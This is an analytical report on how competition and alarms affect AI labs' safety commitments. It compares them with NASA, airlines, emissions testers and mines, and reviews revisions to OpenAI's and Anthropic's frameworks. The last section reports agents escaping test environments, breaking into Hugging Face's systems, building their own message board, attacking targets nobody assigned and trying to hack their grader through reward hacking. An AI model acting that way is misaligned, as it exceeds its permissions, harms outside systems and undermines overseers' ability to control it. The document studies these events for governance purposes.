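NASA received extra funding after the Challenger accident, but budget cuts followed. NASA's head in the 1990s, Daniel Goldin, adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", and the agency cut its safety staff again and left more of the work to contractors. Building the International Space Station added deadlines. Successful missions revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, which made the cuts seem reasonable. When foam hit Columbia, managers decided that it was no threat despite their engineers' concerns, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalled a NASA lunch after the board reported, where one woman burst into tears and told her, "I can't believe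 we did this again".

Polidoro treats NASA as an organisation that forgot. Vaughan is more cautious. She notes that the White House and Congress set NASA's budget and goals, and she thinks nobody can know how much of the decline came from forgetting. She also warns that people looking back notice the changes that failed but not the accidents that other changes prevented. The difference matters for AI because training and reminders might help an organisation that has forgotten an accident, but they would do little for one whose funders demand more launches than it can safely manage.

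A fixed budget and a public schedule were enough to weaken NASA's attention to safety in the years before the Columbia accident, even though the shuttle no longer competed for commercial satellite launches. An agreement between AI labs to stop racing might therefore remove one cause of carelessness but leave others.

An AI lab would repeat NASA's pattern only if its systems misbehaved often in ways that seldom did visible damage. An agent that exceeds its permissions a hundred times without causing harm can come to seem safe, but this is evidence only that those particular actions were harmless, and a more capable model may take different ones.

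### Airlines with less money

A firm that is short of money may cut safety spending before customers can notice the cuts. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She estimated how an airline's accident rate depended on the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue), allowing for flight length, experience, foreign routes and general improvements over time. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident also reduces profits in the year it happens.

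Airlines with profit margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. That estimate is fairly uncertain. But the link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it does not simply reflect good managers making some airlines both more profitable and safer. For the same rise in margin, this second comparison implies about a fifth fewer accidents among the smaller airlines, but she found no clear effect among the largest.

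Low profit is different from competition, although competition can cause it. The United States opened its airlines to freer competition in 1978, and Rose found no sign that accident risk increased afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to set and enforce safety standards throughout.

A later study by Madsen covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal, perhaps because small savings could then determine whether managers reached it. If AI firms behave similarly, a lab that is close to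 meeting a revenue target or launch date may be more tempted to shorten its testing than one that is far behind.

It is unclear whether the leading labs resemble large airlines or small ones. They can raise huge sums, but Rose suggested that the largest airlines might have stayed safe in financially bad years because officials inspected them more closely. Labs would need similar inspection before anyone could assume that their size protects the public.

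### Testing stations with more rivals

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, mostly at private garages. Because the state fixes the price of the test, garages can attract customers only in other ways, such as passing cars that ought to fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth far more than the test fee.

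Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra rival meant that a station passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect remained after Bennett and colleagues accounted for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

Some stations test only the vehicles of their own police department, university or utility, so they cannot lose customers to a neighbour. These stations did not become more lenient when they had more stations nearby, which suggests that competition caused the leniency elsewhere. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. New stations were the most lenient, which suggests that entrants lead the decline in standards. Stations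 were lenient even under a regulator that audited every station at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Carmakers may respond to rivals in a similar way. Volkswagen admitted using devices that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car behaved. Researchers then modelled the industry and linked fierce competition to more cheating, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*.

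The result for testing stations applies to AI when customers want less caution and other people suffer the harm. For example, a customer who wants help with a cyberattack will prefer the model that refuses least. When the user is the victim, as with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, the customer has more reason to want safety, although people can also prefer a product that harms them. Outside evaluators would also have the same reason as the garages to be lenient if AI companies could choose among them and pay the one they liked.

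### Mines whose owners had to report

Publicity produced the opposite result in US mines. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010, and Congress responded by adding a mine safety rule to a banking law. Companies registered with the SEC had to list serious safety citations at their mines in their regular financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, they also had to report it within four business days. A federal agency already published this information on its website, usually within a day of the inspection.

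Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines, before and after the reporting rule. The two groups had followed similar trends since 2000. After the rule, mines whose owners had to report received 11 per cent fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison suggested they would have had without it. Workers in the coal mines also produced less per hour, which cost the companies about 0.9 per cent of revenue, so the owners were paying for at least some of the extra safety.

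Public anger over the disaster could have affected the two groups differently. To test this, the researchers looked at a 2006 mine safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to all mines. They found no difference in how the groups responded. Investors' reactions most likely explain the later difference. A company's share price fell by 0.41 per cent on average after it reported an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment.

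This is probably the best evidence from any industry that attention alone can change a firm's safety priority, because the rule released almost no new facts. But managers already had access to their own mines' records, and the rule made those records easier for shareholders to see. The study therefore supports making other people aware of a firm's risks more than it supports making the firm's own staff aware of them.

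AI companies already mention AI risks in their filings, with little apparent effect, as the record after public harms showed. But they mostly choose the wording themselves, whereas a mine owner has to report what a government inspector found at a named site. For AI disclosures to have a similar effect, inspectors would have to visit labs regularly and judge them against fixed standards, and shareholders would have to care about the results.

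### How AI differs from the older industries

The table compares the conditions that made it easier or harder to keep these industries careful.

| Setting | Who bears most of the harm | Can outsiders trace it? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Patients | Often, but slowly | FDA approval before sale |
| Space shuttle | The crew | Yes, through a public inquiry | A safety panel that inspected infrequently |
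| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Yes, accidents are hard to hide | Federal standards and inspection |
| Emissions tests | People who breathe polluted air | Almost never to one station | Open and covert state audits |
| Mines | Miners | Yes, to a particular mine | At least two to four inspections a year |
| AI | Users, bystanders or the whole public | Sometimes, but less easily when several firms are involved | Often only with the firm's consent |

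AI firms also release products much faster than drug companies. A drug takes years to develop, and its dangers can take years more to appear. According to the news site Flatland, Yale researchers found that 71 of 222 drugs approved in the first decade of this century later needed a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public safety announcement, and these came a median of 4.2 years after approval. An AI lab would have replaced its model several times in that period. A harm that emerges slowly might therefore involve a product the lab no longer sells, built by people who have moved to other teams.

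Short release cycles also let a lab correct a visible fault within days. But they bring the next launch, with its deadline and promotions, soon after any alarm. AI firms might therefore both respond to a safety problem and forget it faster than drug companies do.

Even a strict regulator depends on what firms tell it. Drug companies must report serious harms to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. Researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business and elsewhere examined more than 1.6 million reports and found that later reports more often involved a patient's death. The number of reports can be misleading too. Rose noted that careful airlines may report more of their minor incidents than careless ones, so a lab that discloses many problems may be more honest than its rivals without being more dangerous.

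### The pattern to expect after an alarm

These cases suggest that an AI firm will at first respond to a serious alarm with real measures, such as a pause, new tests and more safety staff. Several releases will then pass without trouble, and managers will take this as evidence that the measures worked or that the danger was exaggerated. The firm will probably keep its new committees and written procedures for longer than it keeps the staff, time and computing power that make them useful. Changes to a lab's published safety rules might be part of this decline, although a lab may also revise them because it has learned something.

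Attention to safety should fade fastest at new firms trying to win customers and at firms just short of a financial target. It should fade more slowly where an outside body keeps inspecting, or where the firm must regularly publish results it did not choose. A lab's actions in the month after an alarm are therefore weak evidence of lasting change. Its testing time and staffing two or three releases later, when journalists have lost interest, would be much better evidence.

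OpenAI's response to the harms linked to ChatGPT in 2025 only partly fits this pattern. The company soon resumed setting targets for daily users, but it kept its safer model. Lawsuits also maintained the outside pressure that usually fades after an accident.

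## Does competition weaken the safety commitments that labs write down?

A *safety framework* is a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, counted thirteen organisations that had frameworks by October 2025 (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). The leading labs have published several revisions of their frameworks, so outsiders can check which promises became weaker and what reasons the labs gave.

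### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it can help people with only basic technical training create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI designed these thresholds around harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

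Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests that estimate whether the model is near a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which can ask for deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. If the model has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, or limiting access. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage before release. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

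OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" normally decide. So at both companies, the people who usually make the final decision are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. The companies can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic's board must approve any change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to protect its public mission), but nobody outside the company has to approve it.

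### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

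Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful models in two situations. If it is about to have a model that can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and no competitor is close, it will wait for a strong safety argument "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them. Neither promise applies when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when a delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. It now says it would strongly consider doing so but has not promised to.

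The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it broadened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

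Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not establish whether some models had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove the risk was high either. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

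The policy's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic weakened the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, and admitted that the situation it described "has not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to other companies and to governments, but they had already considered one unlikely. They preferred an open admission to Anthropic keeping the promise and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception, which would have tempted the company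 to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

Williams and Freund also valued two additions. Anthropic must now publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead with them. It must also publish a list of safety goals and report on its progress. However, Anthropic chooses the goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for these goals, a relatively cheap way to make itself more accountable.

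Anthropic did follow the old policy when it had to introduce its third level of safeguards (ASL-3) in May 2025. These included software that blocks requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and better protection against theft. The company says the policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, and that it could introduce them at reasonable cost. It replaced the policy before reaching levels that might have been much more expensive. This shows that a written commitment can lead a company to do safety work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted a long delay to keep one.

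### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote about rivals

| Lab | First framework | First broad clause about rivals | What the lab wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | February 2025 | Whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. |
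| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. |

OpenAI can use its clause only under strict conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's 2024 exception did not require its safeguards to be stronger than the rival's. News coverage at the time, including *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), linked OpenAI's clause to growing pressure to release models quickly.

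In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not yet done so in August 2026, when its Astra model appeared to have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI promised a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) but did not say whether it would keep the clause about rivals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows that the company was still using the framework's Critical threshold to classify Astra when it released the model in September.

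Google DeepMind removed the sentence in the table in September 2025 but kept a milder version of the idea, writing that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. It may also use weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection. Williams and colleagues found similar but less explicit reasoning in the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta, for example, treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that model.

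### Does a rival's dangerous model make yours harmless?

These clauses depend on *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon. A second lab could spend months teaching an equally capable model to refuse, but a terrorist would use the first one. The second lab would lose time and customers while making the world hardly any safer. The careful firm in the race models faces the same problem when it slows down alone.

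Williams and colleagues think it often makes sense to measure a model's risk against a baseline, such as a world without AI. They object to using a competitor's model as the baseline, partly because labs know too little about one another. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's model from press releases and published test scores would be even harder. Safeguards are harder still to assess, since a company may keep some of them secret. Competitive pressure could also lead a lab to underrate its rival's precautions.

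Mistakes of this kind could defeat even OpenAI's condition that it stay more careful than its rival. Imagine two labs whose safeguards both score 10 on an invented scale. Each underestimates the other by two points and is willing to drop to one point above its estimate. The first lab thinks its rival is at 8 and drops to 9. The second thinks the first is now at 7 and drops to 8. The first then drops to 7, and so on, with each lab believing throughout that it is the more careful one.

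Even if a lab has perfect information, a second poorly protected model can add to the danger. A criminal may not know about the first one, or may find it hard to use. Two models with different strengths may also give a criminal more help together than either would alone.

The number of accidents a model causes depends on how many people use it. Suppose a chatbot without protections seriously harms one user in a million (an invented figure). If a rival with 10 million users has already removed its protections, about 10 people will be harmed. If a lab with 500 million users then does the same, about 500 more will be harmed, and the rival's earlier decision does not reduce that number.

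The risk of losing control of a model also grows with each risky model. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, and note that a second could double the risk. With six such models, the chance that at least one escapes would be 5.9 per cent if the risks are independent, yet each lab could truthfully call its own addition small. Escaped models might also make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

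The marginal-risk argument is most convincing for protection against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, a thief gains little by stealing a lab's copy. The European Union's code of practice seems to allow comparisons with freely available models for this purpose. But the argument is weak for chatbots that harm their own users and for systems that might escape control. Other industries rarely use it, and Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax safety standards by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people. A lab that recognised a danger and later weakened its protection might also find it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

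### Chips, staff and time for testing

A lab can keep its written rules unchanged and still give its staff too few resources to carry them out. Kahn reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company closed in 2024, never got near the 20 per cent of computing power it had been promised.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was based only on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and would not grow as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold (a hypothetical figure), an even split over the four years would give the team only 0.5 per cent of the new total each year, even if the company kept the promise in full.

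In August 2026, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the figure does not cover all of OpenAI's chips. The monitoring takes significant computing power, but its purpose is to catch bad behaviour, so it does not fulfil the old promise of 20 per cent for alignment research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also increasing the computing power it uses to understand how its systems reason, but gave no figure.

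The evidence about safety staff is less clear. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up, so it would rely on automated tests with periodic deeper studies. This supports a more limited conclusion than that year's reports that safety testing had been cut to days. Automated tests need not be worse, since a lab can repeat them on every version of a model. But they measure indirect signs of danger, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, showed how easily good test results can outweigh testers' doubts.

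Faster releases can make thorough testing less useful even when a lab is willing to pay for it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models could help with dangerous biology. The company said in 2026 that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A lab could hold back its next model until the results arrive, but the delay would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

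### Copying the good rules and the exceptions

Supporters of safety frameworks say these frameworks have started a *race to the top*, in which one firm's higher standard leads its competitors to raise theirs. Anthropic says it hoped for this when it published its policy in 2023. OpenAI had a framework by December 2023, and Google DeepMind had one by 2024. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its choice of which risks to track. The footnote is better evidence of influence than the dates alone, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to credit its rivals.

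Williams and Freund note that the frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to explain how it meets some of these legal requirements, while describing its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Voluntary frameworks may therefore have their most lasting effect through laws that make it harder for a company to abandon them.

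Labs may copy exceptions as well as safeguards. Anthropic broadened its clause about rivals in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April. This order does not prove that they copied one another, since all three were responding to the same market. But Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the reports it introduced.

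Independent ratings suggest that competing companies can still have very different safety standards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Winter 2025 AI Safety Index in December 2025. According to Axios' *AI+* (2025), the index found a large and widening gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on one side and xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud on the other. The Chinese companies had published no safety framework. Anthropic had the best overall score, but no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

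The gap between these firms' ratings suggests that competition alone does not determine their standards. But the ratings partly measure openness, because companies could give the Future of Life Institute more information by answering its questions, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer. The institute also called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems in 2023, so it judges companies by a standard that few of them accept. The index was also published before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

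### Which changes competition explains

The clauses about rivals are the clearest effect of competition, since a lab without rivals would not need them. Competition was probably also the decisive reason for Anthropic's 2026 revision, although the company gave others. Without rivals, Anthropic would still have had ambiguous tests and security standards that nobody could meet, but it could have waited for better ones without losing its place at the frontier. Investors might have objected to a long delay, as NASA's funders did to missed launch dates, so Anthropic might still have revised its promise.

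Some changes to safety commitments have causes other than competition. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time between its main rounds of testing from three months to six. It had just finished a round three days late and said the short deadline favoured frequent tests over good ones (Anthropic, 2026). In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic capability (Fortune, 2025). The company said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with the problem through other policies. Dropping the category also removed a possible obstacle to launches, but there is no direct evidence that this was the motive.

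The timing of two revisions at Anthropic is more troubling. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address did not call for such protection.

The second revision concerned AI that can do research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had published a report on Opus 4.6's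 potential for sabotage in the meantime, so it did not abandon the work. But a threshold constrains a company much less if the company raises it just as its models approach it. Competition may have increased the pressure to raise the threshold, but a company without rivals could be tempted to do the same.

Labs have also made their rules stricter while competing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework focused much more on misaligned models used inside the company than the previous one did, although ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized it for insufficient detail on how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, after a break-in by one of its models and the arrival of capabilities that the old text had treated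 as a future problem.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects competition as an excuse for weaker promises. He told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI companies had spent years stalling meaningful regulation, and so "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". The charge applies less to Anthropic, which has argued for transparency laws. But Anthropic's efforts so far seemed inadequate to Williams and Freund, who argued that if it believes no company can stay careful on its own, it should be working harder for rules that bind everyone.

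## What did OpenAI and Anthropic change after the agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to respond to a danger that had already appeared, rather than the expected ones the labs had written their safety frameworks for. AI *agents* (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against real computer systems during tests. Alarm rose sharply at both companies while they kept competing for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public. The following months are the closest thing to a test of whether awareness changes priorities at frontier labs. The test is rough because it mostly concerns two labs, and there is no comparable lab without that alarm to compare them with.

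### What the agents did

During an internal test at OpenAI, several models got out of their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that researchers later discovered the agents had built their own message board. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt, and he called the economic damage minimal. Marcus (2026), a harsh critic of OpenAI, noted in *Pause OpenAI, now* that the company had switched off some of its internal guardrails for the exercise, which made the incident somewhat less bad than it looked.

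Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Somebody had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in its tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta also reported that its models had escaped test environments.

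Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents were trying to get a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept assuming it was in a simulation even after it saw evidence that it was on the live internet. Both companies partly blamed their *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for success. If a practice task is badly designed, a model can earn the reward by cheating, and it may go on to cheat elsewhere. Repairing thousands of such tasks takes skilled people, and many people with those skills work on making the models more capable.

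### The pauses of August and September

In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced it was also pausing some model work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources towards safety.

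*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the training pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that is supposed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stop the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite course. On 14 August it published a 186-page risk report arguing that its most capable models did not need a pause, given the safeguards it described. But it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. It was also heavily using an unreleased system, called Model 2 in the report, for coding and producing data. The company admitted to being less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according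 to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. If Anthropic had done nothing else, this would be a clear case of a company becoming more worried without slowing down.

About two weeks later, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its July incidents. The pause probably overlapped in part with the publication of the risk report. Commentators who said then that OpenAI had become the more cautious of the two did not know about the pause.

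OpenAI soon decided that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It released the model anyway in early September, but at first allowed only trusted testers to use its strongest cybersecurity abilities. It also warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported. The delay can't have lasted more than about five weeks, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was due to safety because they don't know the original launch date.

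OpenAI paused again later that month. By its own later account, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after another agent escaped from a training environment, and did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### From Amodei's first essay to his second

Amodei's September essay was the most explicit statement by a lab's leader that recent events had changed his mind. He had thought it made little sense to slow AI down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that in 6 to 12 months,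 a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

Most of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and on governments. But he committed Anthropic to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators had begun work by the end of November.

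In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and ordinary internal use. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension removes a direct route to harm, but it may also make the tests less realistic, which matters because part of the original problem was that a model wrongly believed it was in a simulation.

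On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and announced three further measures at Anthropic. The company had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Despite that headline, the delay was to training and did not affect the models Anthropic already sold, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

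Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It had moved dozens of others in recent months and said their transfer was indefinite.

The third measure was a trial waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay is meant to give people time to examine the model before it helps build a better one. Amodei suggested that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's trial.

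| Date in 2026 | Response | Trigger | Cost | Can outsiders check it? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security | Earlier than the July incidents | Lost product work | Only with staff records | Unknown |
| July to August | Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models | Its own two incidents | Several weeks of training | No, it announced the pause afterwards | Yes, the pause was temporary |
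| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Hugging Face attack and signs of misalignment | Two weeks of training | No | Yes, after two weeks |
| August | OpenAI slows Astra | Possible Critical cyber abilities | Up to about five weeks of sales | The release date, but not the reason | Yes, it released Astra in September with limits |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes a risk report and sees no need for a pause | Regular reporting, plus the incidents | Small | Partly, in a redacted version | Its disclosure of a training pause soon complicated the message |
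| September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its best models | An agent's escape | "Real", by its own account | No | Apparently, since it had a newer internal model by November |
| September | Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators | Hugging Face attack and faster AI progress | Staff time and some secrecy | Yes, through the evaluators | No |
| October | Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | Claude's actions on real websites | Less realistic tests | Only through the evaluators | Unknown |
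| November | Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher internal standard, with no incident | At least six weeks | Only through the evaluators | Due to end in January |
| November | Anthropic moves over 100 more staff | The same standard | Lost capability work | Only through the evaluators | Still under way |
| November | Anthropic tries a 14-day wait | Self-improving AI | Up to 14 days per new model | Only through the evaluators | It is a trial |

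Most of these steps meet the definition of a costly action, at least by the companies' own accounts. Two labs paused training on models they badly wanted while they were courting investors. But the pauses were short, and each company decided when to end its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

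### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

A lab loses less by pausing if its rivals pause too. In September, Altman told staff that he was open to a slowdown alongside other labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how to measure such a slowdown. Labs would agree on a limit to how good their models may become at predicting text, and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

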